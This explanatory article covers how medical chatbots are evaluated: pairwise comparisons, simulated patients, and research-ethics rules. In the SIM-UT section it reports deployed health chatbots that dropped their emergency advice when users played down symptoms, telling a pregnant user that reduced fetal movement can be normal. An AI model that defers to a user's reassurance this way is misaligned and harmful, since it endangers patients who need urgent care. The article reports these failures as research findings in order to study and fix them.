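# Human Preference Comparisons of Medical Chatbot Conversations

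## What it means to compare two medical conversations

A medical chatbot is a computer program that holds a written conversation with someone about their health. Most current ones run on a large language model, which is software that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. People who build or buy these chatbots want to know which is better. One common way to find out is to run two of them on the same case and have a person read both conversations and judge which is better, or that they are equal. This judgment is called a pairwise comparison.

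The rater usually gives a separate verdict on each of several criteria, four of which are common. Empathy is how much the wording conveys understanding, care and respect to the rater. Coherence is how well the turns follow from one another without needless repetition, and fluency is how natural and grammatical the language is. Questioning skill is how well the system draws out the facts needed to assess the patient. After many comparisons, researchers report each system's win rate, which is the share of comparisons it won.

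The conversations run over several turns. The patient opens with a complaint, often a vague one. The chatbot asks a question, bases its next question on the answer, and eventually gives an assessment or advice, such as what the problem might be and how soon to see a doctor.

### Why exam questions do not test this

Most tests of medical language models have used examination questions, which describe a patient's age, symptoms, history and test results in a paragraph and ask for the diagnosis. The question writer has already supplied what a doctor would learn by interviewing the patient and left out most of what doesn't matter, so a model can answer correctly without deciding what to ask.

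*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' diagnoses change when they have to ask for the information they need. It gave seven models 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in two forms. In one, the model received the whole case at once. In the other, it received a single sentence with the patient's age, sex and complaint, and had up to 50 turns to order tests and question a patient simulated by software, who answered only what the model asked. The share of diagnoses that were right or partly right fell for every model in conversation, by 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points, and the ranking changed. GPT-6 Luna came first with the full case, at 83.9%, and third in conversation, at 47.4%.

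Some of that loss comes from missing test results, since the full case includes results that may point straight to the diagnosis. Lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain the loss well, because the other models all improved when Ravenda and colleagues gave them the transcripts of the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, without its diagnosis. Llama 4 Scout rose from 23.6% to 48.0%. The team left larger reasoning models for later work, so the size of the loss may differ for those models.

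*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 exam cases into consultations and found that the scores of fifteen models dropped by roughly 13 to 39 points. Some 90 to 99% of the models' questions were relevant, but the conversations recovered only 10 to 37% of the fields in the patient's record, so a conversation can look sensible at every step and still miss most of the record. Experiments that gave the same case in two forms are better evidence than *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which compares scores on different questions with different marking. It reports a larger gap, with GPT-5 scoring 90% on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, and 41% on its first reply to real patients.

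### One cough, two conversations

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man writes to a chatbot that he has a cough. He has also coughed up a little blood twice in the past week, but he will mention the blood only if the chatbot asks about it.

Chatbot A tells the patient it is sorry to hear about his cough and that a cough can wear a person down. It asks how long he has had it (three weeks) and whether it keeps him awake (sometimes). It explains that most coughs follow a cold and clear up on their own, suggests warm drinks and rest, and tells him to see a doctor if he is no better in two weeks.

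Chatbot B asks how long he has had the cough, then whether anything comes up with it, such as phlegm or blood. He mentions the blood. It asks whether he smokes (he does) and then asks again how long he has had the cough. It tells him that a doctor needs to look into the blood within the next few days and will probably order a chest X-ray. It expresses no sympathy.

Suppose a rater reads the two conversations side by side, gives a verdict on each criterion, and then does the same for nineteen other cases. The table shows her verdicts on the cough case and her tally for all twenty.

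| Criterion | Verdict on the cough | Reason | A better | B better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | A | B never acknowledges how he feels | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Coherence | A | B asks about duration twice | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Fluency | Equal | Both write good, natural English | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Questioning skill | B | Only B found out about the blood | 4 | 14 | 2 |

A has a win rate of 65% on empathy, and B has one of 70% on questioning skill. On fluency, the win rate depends heavily on how the researchers count the eleven ties. Adding the four rows gives A 32 wins and B 28, which would make A the better chatbot overall, even though it was clearly the worse one for the man with the cough. This is a good reason to report criteria separately and to be suspicious of any single figure that combines them.

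The rater also knew about the blood only because it came up in B's conversation. Someone who read only A's conversation, without the case notes, would have seen two reasonable questions and some reasonable advice. Comparing two conversations about the same patient can expose an omission that neither would show alone, but only if one chatbot asked the question the other missed.

### Who plays the patient and who judges

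Studies usually avoid real patients, for ethical and practical reasons. Many instead use a simulated patient, which is a language model instructed to answer as a patient with a given case. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes one that first sorts each message from the chatbot into one of ten types and then answers by rule. If the question matches something in the patient's record, the simulated patient supplies that fact. It answers no if the record has nothing on the subject, and asks for a more specific question if the chatbot's is too vague.

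Their sample consultation is much like the cough example. The patient has a lump by the ear that keeps bleeding. The chatbot asks about growth, pain, water in the ear and earlier ear disease, and the patient answers no each time. The patient has already had an MRI scan but mentions it only when the chatbot recommends imaging.

Other studies use patient actors, trained people who play a patient from a script. Medical schools call them standardised patients and use them to examine students. Patient actors cost more than software and are harder to use at scale, so Liao and colleagues wanted a replacement. Google's researchers used patient actors to test AMIE, an experimental diagnostic chatbot. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), the actors rated each consultation afterwards on five-point scales, and specialist physicians rated the conversations separately.

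Those physicians were expert raters, meaning clinicians who judge conversations. Lay raters do the same job without medical training. In the cough case, a lay rater might give most weight to A's kindness and assume its advice is sound, while a clinician would probably focus on the question A never asked.

### Comparing or scoring

Instead of comparing two conversations, a rater can score a single conversation on each criterion, often from 1 to 5. This is called a rating scale, or Likert scale. Researchers working on general chatbots, the kind that make small talk, debated whether to use scores or comparisons before the question came up in medicine, and the side-by-side method comes from their work.

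In the late 2010s, researchers mostly used two tests to evaluate chatbots. In one, people compared two possible replies to a single message, which is quick but cannot show whether a chatbot repeats itself later on. In the other, people held a whole conversation with one chatbot and then scored it. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) combined the two. Raters saw two whole conversations side by side, attended only to the chatbot in each, and answered a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" They had to pick one of the two chatbots and could not call a tie.

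The case against scores was that some people mark harshly and others generously, and that the first system a person sees affects the scores they give the rest. A harsh rater who compares two conversations is harsh on both. Comparison also seemed somewhat better at detecting small differences. In one set of ten pairings among four chatbots and a human, comparison found statistically significant differences in eight and scores in six. The wording of the question also affected how often raters agreed. For questions about which speaker was more interesting, agreement among about twenty raters ranged from 69.6% to 86.7% depending on the phrasing.

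The next year, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) adopted the procedure as its main evaluation. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) notes as a drawback that the procedure takes two stages, because some people must hold the conversations and others must then judge them, although each conversation can be used in several comparisons.

Later evidence is more mixed. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried five methods on the same chatbots and found that none was best overall. In one test, they compared a chatbot with a copy of itself that was free to give shorter replies. Raters who compared whole conversations preferred the original 77% of the time, while scores given at the end of a conversation translated into a win rate of only 58%. When the opponent was a much smaller model of the same family, scores separated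 the two slightly better, with a win rate of 60% against 56% for comparison. Smith and colleagues suspect that comparison did so well in the first test because differences in length are obvious side by side. If so, comparison is more sensitive partly because it picks up differences in length, which may not be a useful measure of a medical chatbot. Length may also affect scores on rating scales. According to *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), an earlier study of AMIE, the chatbot wrote far more than the physicians, and this may have influenced the specialists' ratings.

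For medical chatbots, the best argument for comparison is probably that good systems score close together near the top of a scale. Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, call this the ceiling effect. For example, in *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models through consultations with simulated patients built from the records of 437 hospital patients. GPT-5 scored the consultations as an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, and took points off for faults on a fixed list, such as half a point for a repeated question. On questioning skill, all twelve averages fell between 4.43 and 4.99 out of 5, so it is hard to know whether a gap of a tenth of a point means anything.

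Niu and colleagues also asked 20 medical experts to check the automatic scoring of 120 consultations, with five experts reviewing each one. The experts rated how well the automatic scores matched their own judgment. Their median ratings ranged from 4.20 to 4.95 out of 5 across all 32 combinations of model and criterion. These ratings support the scoring but do not directly measure how good the chatbots were.

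The chatbots also had clear faults. The same twelve models averaged only 2.08 to 3.02 for information coverage, which measures how much of the relevant history the model asked about. GPT-5.5 had the highest score for questioning skill, 4.99, but did not ask about past medical history in about 93% of consultations. Its score could still be high because the questioning scale deducted points for bad questions, not for omitted ones.

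Pairwise comparison doesn't show when both chatbots fail in the same way. If both skip the patient's history, the rater sees no difference on that point and decides on something else. If chatbot B had also failed to ask about blood, the rater could still have named a winner on questioning skill, and the win rate would have looked the same as if both had been excellent. A rating scale would let her record the shared failure by giving both a 1.

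In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians chose between two answers and also scored each from −2 to +2. GPT-OSS 120B had the strongest preference score, but 18% of its harmlessness ratings were −1 or −2, which indicate materially misleading or clinically unsafe content. That percentage could not have been calculated from the clinicians' choices alone. The study compared single answers rather than conversations, and the models did not all answer the same questions.

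Some studies combine comparisons with elements of absolute ratings. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has clinicians compare two models on their own questions and choose A, B, tie or neither. "Neither" lets a clinician reject both, but not say how bad they were. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, collected both scores and comparisons. Steigerwald and Albrecht had raters sort six-word subject lines for counselling emails into good, fair and poor, then rank the lines within each group. This order seems sensible for medical conversations too. A clinician who knew about the blood would first rate chatbot A's questioning "poor", and only then consider which chatbot was kinder.

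## Why studies keep real patients out, and when that is justified

If the man with the cough had been a real patient, chatbot A would have told someone coughing up blood to rest and wait two weeks. A rater might have marked A down for it a month later, too late to help him. Researchers run these comparisons because they don't yet know how good the chatbots are, so they have to expect some bad advice, and a real patient might follow it.

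That argument is about harm, which is probably what most people mean when they say that using real patients would be unethical. Researchers have other reasons too, and the word "ethics" tends to cover all of them. Studies with patients need informed consent and an ethics committee's approval, which take time. Medical records are private. Patients are expensive to recruit and hard to control in an experiment. These reasons don't all lead to the same substitute for real patients, and some still apply when software plays the patient.

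### The reasons researchers give

Some papers give the risk of harm as a reason to keep real patients out. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had language models question a simulated patient about 2,000 written cases. They argue that this reduces "potential ethical and safety concerns of early LLM interactions with real patients". The word "early" limits the objection to the stage when nobody knows what the model will do.

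*Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement for a model meant for hospital diagnosis. The cases came from inpatients at top-tier Chinese hospitals, whose illnesses are more complicated than those of typical outpatients. The model dealt only with two software agents, which replayed what the patients and specialists had done according to the records, and specialists reviewed its diagnoses. The aim was "mitigating ethical risks and potential harm". *DIAL* (2025), a study of a mental-health chatbot, addresses a milder concern. Its simulated users let developers test changes "without exposing users to suboptimal experiences".

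Other papers cite cost. *Interactive Evaluation for Medical LLMs via Task-oriented Dialogue System* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) says that using actual humans as patients can be "prohibitively expensive". Liao and colleagues made a similar complaint about role-players. According to *PSI-Bench* (2026), researchers have studied simulated users since the mid-1990s because real conversations are costly and difficult to collect.

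Johri and colleagues used software to simulate 10,000 conversations in 48 to 72 hours, and experts spent another 15 to 16 hours on evaluation. They estimated that the same job with people would take about 500 hours of playing patients and 650 hours of expert evaluation. Simulation saves the 500 hours, but most of the saving in evaluation time comes from experts reading only a subset of the conversations. At four minutes each, they could read about 240 in 16 hours. They could also read only a sample of conversations with human patients.

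Cost and the risk of harm also justify different substitutes for real patients. A patient actor who is told that a bloody cough can wait two weeks comes to no harm, because the actor isn't ill. The risk of bad advice is therefore a reason to replace patients with actors, but not to replace actors with software. The reasons for using software are that it costs less and makes it easier to run many conversations. Researchers who use software-simulated patients and cite only ethics haven't explained why they didn't use actors.

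Privacy is a separate problem because it concerns records and transcripts rather than treatment. In *MedDialogRubrics*, Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) built 5,200 cases from medical encyclopedias and clinical guidelines without using real patient records, and they cite "privacy and data-governance concerns" as a reason. They also attribute the shortage of real multi-turn medical conversations to study to strict privacy law.

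Many simulated patients are based on real records, though, so the privacy problem remains. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions, draws on a US database of de-identified hospital records. The researchers worked under a data use agreement, sent the data to OpenAI only through an account with zero data retention, and ran the open models on their own machines. Liu and colleagues warn that using a commercial model to play the patient may lead to privacy breaches. Gong's team avoided these problems by writing cases from textbook descriptions, which probably made the cases less realistic.

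Control may be the best practical reason to keep real patients out of pairwise comparisons. A rater needs two conversations about the same case, but a real patient would start the second having already been through the first. Once chatbot B had asked the man with the cough about blood, he would probably have mentioned it to chatbot A unprompted. He would also have gone home with two opinions, one of them dangerous. An actor or a program can start both conversations from the same facts.

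Studies may exclude patients for ethical reasons or for convenience. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, recommend simulation for groups that would be "difficult, slow, or ethically complex to recruit for live evaluation". Someone who is severely depressed, or who struggles with a consent form, may need extra help to give real consent. An ethics committee is right to ask about that, but researchers in a hurry might simply leave such people out.

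### What the rules require

Neither of the two best-known sets of rules forbids testing a chatbot on patients. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) sets out ethical principles for medical research with people, including research on data that identifies them. The importance of the research must outweigh the risks and burdens to participants, and an independent ethics committee must approve the plan before the study begins. Participants must agree freely, after hearing about the aims, methods and risks, and may withdraw at any time. If the risks turn out to outweigh the benefits, the researchers must decide whether to change or stop the study.

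The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects, makes similar demands, mainly of research that the federal government conducts or funds. An institutional review board, the American name for an ethics committee, must find that the researchers have kept the risks low and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge. The board can waive consent only if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver.

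A study with real patients needs both their consent and an acceptable level of risk. Even if a patient with a cough signed a consent form, it would not be acceptable to let a chatbot advise him unsupervised. A study in which a nurse read every reply before he saw it might well get approval.

A study that replaces patients may still have human participants, since somebody has to judge the conversations and somebody may play the patient. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is roughly a living person about whom researchers gather information by dealing with them directly, or whose identifiable private information they use. Whether a judge or an actor is a subject therefore depends on what the information is about. A doctor who says that chatbot B asked better questions is giving information about the chatbot. But if the researchers want to know whether doctors and nurses judge differently,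 they are gathering information about the doctor, who has probably become a participant. Similarly, actors who play patients from a script are doing a job, but researchers who study how the conversation made them feel are gathering information about them.

Studies differ in whether they seek ethics review. For *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), fifteen experts rated 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. The researchers treated the experts as professional collaborators, got their written consent, and decided without an institutional ruling that the study needed no formal ethics review. Shawon and colleagues asked George Mason University's review board, which ruled that their project, in which two members of the research staff annotated simulated conversations, was "not research" on human subjects as the US health department defines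 it. In *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (2026), nursing students and nursing experts took part in the experiments, with ethics approval and signed consent.

These differences may be reasonable. Students who fill in questionnaires for an experiment are more clearly participants than colleagues who label transcripts. Asking the board still seems better, because researchers who decide for themselves have an interest in the answer. The question also matters in practice, since raters of medical conversations may have to read about suicide or psychosis. *PatientHub* (2026), a toolkit for building simulated patients, advises researchers to follow human-subjects procedures whenever trainees or clinicians take part, and to put their well-being first.

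### What simulated patients can test safely

Even if approval and cost were no obstacle, simulation would still be useful for studying situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Suppose that one conversation in fifty hides an emergency. A study of 500 real patients would then include about ten emergencies, and each one the chatbot missed would put somebody in danger. With simulated patients, researchers can hide an emergency in every conversation, and can have the patient insist that it's nothing, as frightened people often do.

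*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three health chatbots that people use through WhatsApp. One helps teachers and parents in South Africa recognise hearing problems in children. One coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, including during pregnancy. The third checks whether people in India can safely join an eight-week pulmonary rehabilitation programme. The team ran each chatbot on two language models: MedGemma, which is built for medicine, and either ChatGPT or Claude.

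A simulated user wrote to the chatbot's WhatsApp number for up to ten exchanges, and an LLM judge then assessed the conversation. Local staff compared the simulated users with samples of real conversations and asked for changes until they found the simulated users representative. The tests ran for two to four rounds, with repairs in between, and produced more than 5,000 turns in total.

The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but deferred to users who played them down, even though the users had added no new medical information. A woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less. After she added that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot told her that this "can be normal". It also accepted that bleeding at 18 weeks was probably fine because the bleeding had followed sex and stopped. The South African chatbot agreed that a child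 with signs of meningitis might simply be getting over an ear infection. The Kenyan chatbot initially kept its warning in only two of the nine scenarios where the user played down symptoms.

After repairs, both Kenyan versions of the chatbot kept to their advice every time. One simulated woman said in turn that the bleeding was tiny, it had basically stopped, she didn't want to waste the hospital's time, she had no pain, her partner was at work, and the bleeding was common according to the internet. The chatbot kept telling her to get medical help without waiting. The repaired South African chatbot did less well. It refused seven times to say that the child could wait until morning, but never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon.

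Some failures came from the software around the model. The Kenyan system could close a conversation when the user wrote "thanks", even if the chatbot had just raised a serious concern. In another case, after the chatbot referred a user to a clinician, the software sent her back to the main menu. Her next message, about "voices telling me to harm the baby", went to the menu, where neither the chatbot nor a human would see it. The message did not come from a real woman, and it is hard to think of an acceptable way to find this fault by testing the system on a woman who was really hearing such voices.

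Mittal and colleagues also doubt that feedback from real users would have exposed the problem, because earlier research found that people rate agreeable answers more highly. For example, a woman who hopes her bleeding is nothing serious will probably be pleased to be told so.

The paper quotes the failures word for word, so there is little doubt about them, but the repairs are harder to judge. The team kept adding scenarios, from 15 to 55 in Kenya, so the later scores come from a different test than the earlier ones. In the first three Kenyan rounds, a fault also let the chatbot carry memories from one simulated user to the next, and it once addressed a farmer as a new mother. The early Kenyan figures, probably including the two out of nine, are therefore rough. Mittal and Mundhra work for UserTrace, the company behind SIM-UT, and their co-authors include staff of the organisations that run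 the chatbots.

Simulation can also show which patients a chatbot serves badly. Shawon and colleagues tested a system that asks about a patient's history and recommends an antidepressant. They built 60 patient profiles from All of Us, a large US collection of health records, and had GPT-4.1 play them in different ways. Some patients had limited health literacy, meaning that they found medical information hard to understand and use, and might mention "my morning pill for my nerves". Others wrote in precise clinical terms, such as "20 mg of fluoxetine for generalized anxiety disorder". Some were distracted or hostile.

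Before choosing a drug, the system has to match each phrase to a term on a fixed medical list. Across 500 conversations, it put the right term first 81.9% of the time for patients with the highest health literacy, 69.6% for the middle group and 47.6% for the lowest. The F1 score of its recommendations, which penalizes both wrong and missing ones and is 1 when there are none, also fell from 0.73 for the highest group to 0.48 for the lowest. Patients usually take an antidepressant for six to twelve weeks before anyone can tell whether it works, so a wrong recommendation could go unnoticed for that long.

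Part of the problem looks fixable. Overall, the system ranked the right term first for 65.9% of the facts, but had it among its top twenty candidates for 80.2%. When the right term was listed but not first, the system might often have found it by asking a question such as "Which pill is that?"

Because the same 60 profiles appeared in every style, the experiment isolates the effect of wording, which would be very difficult with real patients. It doesn't show that people with limited health literacy talk like the simulated ones. The description of the limited-health-literacy style called for slang, vague quantities and short, broken sentences, which a system that relies on exact terms was bound to handle poorly. Shawon and colleagues have not yet compared their simulated conversations with real ones, but plan to do so in a trial.

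Researchers can script other awkward behaviour in the same way. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, the simulated patient has settled on a wrong diagnosis and stresses the symptoms that fit it, while still mentioning those that don't. But simulated users are unrealistically cooperative by default, so Mittal's team had to write the resistance into its scenarios. Tests scripted this way therefore cover only the dangers that researchers have thought of.

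### Who carries the risk instead

In its summary of the work by Johri and colleagues, Harvard Medical School credits simulation with "eliminating the risk of exposing real patients to unverified AI tools". Simulation removes this risk only during the test. If a company then releases the chatbot, the first real patients to use it are customers who have signed no consent form and have no ethics committee protecting them, and there may be nobody recording what goes wrong. Some of the chatbots in SIM-UT were already in use when the tests exposed their failures.

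The objection is stronger for people whom research tends to leave out. Shawon and colleagues point out that limited health literacy is more common among people who are older, poorer, less educated or severely depressed, and their system served these patients worst. In India, the MedGemma version of the screening chatbot handled English correctly but consistently missed phrases such as "sirf ek hafte se" ("only for a week") in Hindi, or in the mixture of Hindi and English that many users write. Such phrases could decide whether someone was fit to join the programme. The team caught this in simulation because they had included the way local people write; if they had tested only in English, Hindi-speaking users would have been the first to encounter the problem.

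Simulation can represent neglected groups in a test, but only as well as its designers understand them. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki recognises that leaving vulnerable groups out of research can worsen existing disparities, and it requires researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion. Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research Ethics Released* (2024) lists the responsible inclusion of underrepresented groups among the key revisions. Under this standard, researchers can't justify excluding a group just by saying that it is ethically complex to recruit.

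The usual reply to the objection is that testing should go in stages, starting with simulation. *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic* compares medical chatbots with self-driving cars and proposes testing the chatbots in detailed simulations of clinical work. Google tested AMIE with patient actors before taking it into a clinic. The people who build simulations mostly agree that further checks must follow. *PatientHub* advises against releasing a chatbot to real users without expert evaluation. *DischargeBench* warns that a strong score does not guarantee comparable performance in practice, and recommends that experts audit a model's answers before clinical use. Mittal and colleagues want live monitoring to continue after release.

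This reply holds only if the later stages happen, and often they don't. Shawon and colleagues cite systematic reviews of mental-health chatbots which found that most evaluations of systems built on language models were still at an early technical stage and did not rigorously test whether patients benefit. Using simulated patients to find faults is much easier to justify than releasing a chatbot because simulated patients did well with it.

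### The Koko experiment

On Koko, an online service, people in distress receive short supportive messages from other users. In January 2023, co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to help write messages to about 4,000 people. The model drafted each message, and a human helper decided what to do with it. Morris reported that recipients rated these messages higher than messages written by humans alone, and that response times fell by half. Koko still withdrew the feature, and Morris wrote that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty."

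Critics accused Koko of experimenting on vulnerable people without informed consent or ethics review. Morris replied that he had worded his announcement badly and that Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge. He said the feature was opt-in and users knew about it while it was live. He also argued that the work would have been exempt from review because the data were anonymous and Koko had no plans to publish a study. It remained in dispute how clearly Koko had informed the recipients of the messages, as opposed to the senders.

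The human helpers reduced the risk, but even by Morris's account, nobody outside Koko had checked whether the risk was acceptable or the explanation was clear. The Common Rule generally doesn't apply to private services that run without federal research money. A university team with a federal grant would have had to submit the same experiment to a review board.

Koko's ratings were valuable evidence because they came from people who had asked for support themselves, which lay raters reading somebody else's conversation can't offer. But Koko could probably have collected similar ratings with clear consent. *DIAL* also used real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, whose users had agreed at sign-up to let researchers use their data with names removed. A review board at New York University approved the study.

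Telling recipients how Koko wrote the messages might have changed their ratings. Review boards can let researchers withhold some details when the risk is minimal, and can require them to explain afterwards. But a board might well have decided that the risk was too high for people in distress.

### What a first study with patients would need

A first study with patients should start from good evidence that the chatbot is safe enough to try, and simulated comparisons are a good way to get it. If chatbot A missed that a simulated patient was coughing up blood, researchers should not let it advise a real patient with the same symptom.

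Ethicists also look for equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty among experts about which option is better for the patient. Whether a win rate reduces that uncertainty depends on the criterion. A's 65% on empathy doesn't show which chatbot would serve patients better. B's 70% on questioning skill, together with the missed blood, is stronger evidence that B would, and a trial that sent half its patients to A would be hard to defend. It would make more sense to compare B with the care that patients would otherwise get.

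That care varies a great deal. Someone who can see a doctor tomorrow has little to gain from an untested chatbot. Some users of the Indian chatbot live where pulmonary rehabilitation isn't available at all, so a chatbot that is only fairly good may still be an improvement for them. The same reasoning could lead researchers to run the riskiest experiments on the people with the least access to care, so an independent committee needs to check it.

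Patients in a first study would also need a clinician watching. Shawon and colleagues argue that supervision makes their system's weaknesses manageable, while releasing it directly to patients would amplify them. But their data suggest some limits to supervision. They replaced some facts in the simulated patients' records with similar but wrong ones, such as prehypertension for hypertension, and had two annotators, one a registered nurse, check the conversations for accuracy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement was 0.73 over all the facts and 0.30 on the altered ones. A supervising nurse would surely catch advice to ignore blood, but might miss a diagnosis that is only slightly wrong.

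Finally, the researchers should decide in advance what would stop the study. One missed emergency might be enough. But catching every emergency wouldn't rule out a high miss rate, because the study would include so few. In the invented example of 500 patients, about ten would have a hidden emergency, and a chatbot that misses 26% of emergencies would still have about a 5% chance of catching all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The clinicians would therefore have to keep watching well after the first study, and testing the chatbot on hundreds of emergencies would still require simulations.

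## Producing two conversations that can be compared

For a fair comparison, researchers need to give both chatbots the same patient, or as near to the same as they can manage. If the man with the cough had told chatbot B about the blood unprompted, just because he was more talkative that day, B would have looked like the better interviewer without asking a better question.

### From a case to a pair of transcripts

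Researchers should first choose the cases, before seeing any results, and should avoid any used to build or tune either chatbot. It also helps to cover a wide range of illnesses. In *The Dialogue That Heals*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 2,800 cases from 21 medical specialties for a test called MAQuE, mostly from exam questions and medical journals.

The next step is to write down what the patient knows. For *PersonaChatBench*, a test of chat assistants in health care and five other fields, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared 200 medical cases. Each has an opening message, a private list of facts that the simulated patient can reveal (27 on average), and material for the graders alone. Only the graders see the diagnosis, unless the patient would already know it. In 25 cases the speaker is a caregiver, so the team also recorded who knows each fact.

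For the cough, the list would include how long he has had it, that he smokes, and that he has coughed up blood twice. It would also need a rule for when to mention the blood. "Mention it only if asked about blood or phlegm" treats both chatbots alike, but "mention it if it seems relevant" leaves the decision to whoever plays the patient.

Both chatbots should then get the same opening message and the same maximum number of turns. There is no standard limit. MAQuE allows 10 rounds and PersonaChatBench allows 20 replies from the doctor. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained a Google model on simulated consultations of up to 60 turns, but penalised it for going past 30, because otherwise it went through symptoms exhaustively. The limit can affect which chatbot wins, since a low one probably favours chatbots that get to the point over more thorough ones.

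After each chatbot has talked to the patient, the researchers remove details that identify the chatbot, such as names and timestamps, and put both transcripts in the same format. Liévin and colleagues labelled theirs "Model A" and "Model B" and randomised the order. If one of the conversations is with a human doctor, the researchers must also remove sentences such as "I am an AI assistant". The transcripts may still differ in length and style, so raters may guess which is which.

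### Inside an early simulated patient

The State Aware Patient Simulator, which Liao and colleagues built in 2024, is an early design with unusually explicit rules. It consists of a state tracker, a memory bank and a response generator.

The state tracker sorts the doctor's messages into the ten types below. The examples are invented.

| Type of message | Example | Simulated patient's response |
|---|---|---|
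| Opening | "Hello, how can I help?" | States the main complaint |
| Specific question, answer in the record | "Have you coughed up any blood?" | Gives that fact |
| Specific question, no answer in the record | "Do you keep birds?" | Answers no or expresses uncertainty |
| Vague question | "Where do you feel unwell?" | Asks for a more specific question |
| Specific advice, result in the record | "You need a chest X-ray." | Gives the result |
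| Specific advice, no result in the record | "You need an allergy test." | Agrees, but gives no result |
| Vague advice | "Look after yourself." | Asks for details |
| Physical request | "Open your mouth wide." | Explains that the consultation is online |
| Other topic | "Seen any good films?" | Returns to the medical problem |
| Conclusion | "Goodbye, and get well soon." | Does not reply |

The tracker works in up to three steps, each with its own instruction to a language model. It first classifies the message as a question, advice, a physical request, another topic or a conclusion. The opening is always the first turn, so it doesn't need to be classified. If the message is a question or advice, the tracker then classifies it as specific or vague. For a specific message, it searches the patient's record and copies out any relevant passage.

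The memory bank consists of a long-term memory containing the record, a working memory containing the response rule for each type of message, and a short-term memory containing the conversation so far. The response generator receives the relevant passage from the record, the rule and the conversation, and writes a reply in the first person. If the chatbot asks about blood, the generator receives the line about blood but not the one about smoking, so it can't easily reveal the smoking.

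Liao and colleagues added the rule about vague questions because chatbots could get more information from the simulated patient by asking such questions repeatedly. The rule prevents this, but it also penalises reasonable open questions. Doctors often begin with one on purpose, and most patients would answer it.

A bigger drawback is that the rule about missing facts may produce false denials, because doctors don't write everything down. On 50 hospital cases, about 91% of GPT-4's questions were specific, but only about 23% matched something in the record, so the rule called for a denial, or at least some uncertainty, in response to roughly two-thirds of its questions. Deng's team instead leaves missing facts unknown, so the patient doesn't deny having allergies just because the record doesn't mention them. This seems clearly better, since a false "no" could steer a good interviewer away from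 the right diagnosis.

### Six tests of its behaviour

To check the simulator, Liao and colleagues prepared 4,000 test questions from 50 other hospital cases. GPT-4 wrote them by playing both doctor and patient, and human reviewers corrected the answers and question types.

Three of the six tests measure how much the simulated patient reveals. Accuracy is whether its answer includes the fact the doctor asked for. Passivity is whether it stops there instead of adding other facts from the record. Caution is whether it reveals nothing from the record when the doctor's question doesn't match anything in it. The other tests check whether it denies symptoms that aren't in the record (honesty), asks for detail when the doctor is vague (guidance), and brings the doctor back to the consultation after an irrelevant remark or an impossible request (focus).

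The simulator came closer to human role-players than the other software patients, and it improved on plain GPT-4 in all six tests. The tests are fairly crude, though, because the accuracy score depends on shared words and the last three tests only check for words from a list. A reply such as "No, but I've had a fever since Monday" could pass the honesty test even if the fever is invented.

### Patients who are harder to interview

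A simulated patient who answers every specific question clearly is too easy for a chatbot to interview. MAQuE adds difficulty in stages. It first splits each record into small facts and lets the patient reveal at most three per turn. It then varies how patients speak. Finally, it makes some of them vague about details or gives them emotions, such as worry or frustration, that can grow or fade depending on what the doctor says.

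Gong and colleagues tried each stage with GPT-4o mini as the doctor. With the basic patient, it uncovered 51% of the facts and reached the right diagnosis in 57.6% of cases. The three-fact limit reduced the share of facts uncovered to 44% but hardly affected diagnostic accuracy. Varied speech lowered accuracy to 52.0%, and vagueness and emotion lowered it to 51.4%. The last stage also raised the doctor's empathy score from 0.43 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1, because patients now expressed feelings that the model could respond to. A comparison of empathy therefore needs a patient who expresses some emotion.

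In ResidencyRL, simulated patients also withhold information. The published example is Wendi, a polite 33-year-old of few words whose lips are badly swollen. The cause is lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she began taking two weeks earlier. Under the instructions on her card, the simulator names the drug only if the doctor asks for its name or class, so a general question like "anything else I should know?" isn't enough. The chatbot learns that she takes a blood pressure pill, asks which one, and gets the diagnosis right.

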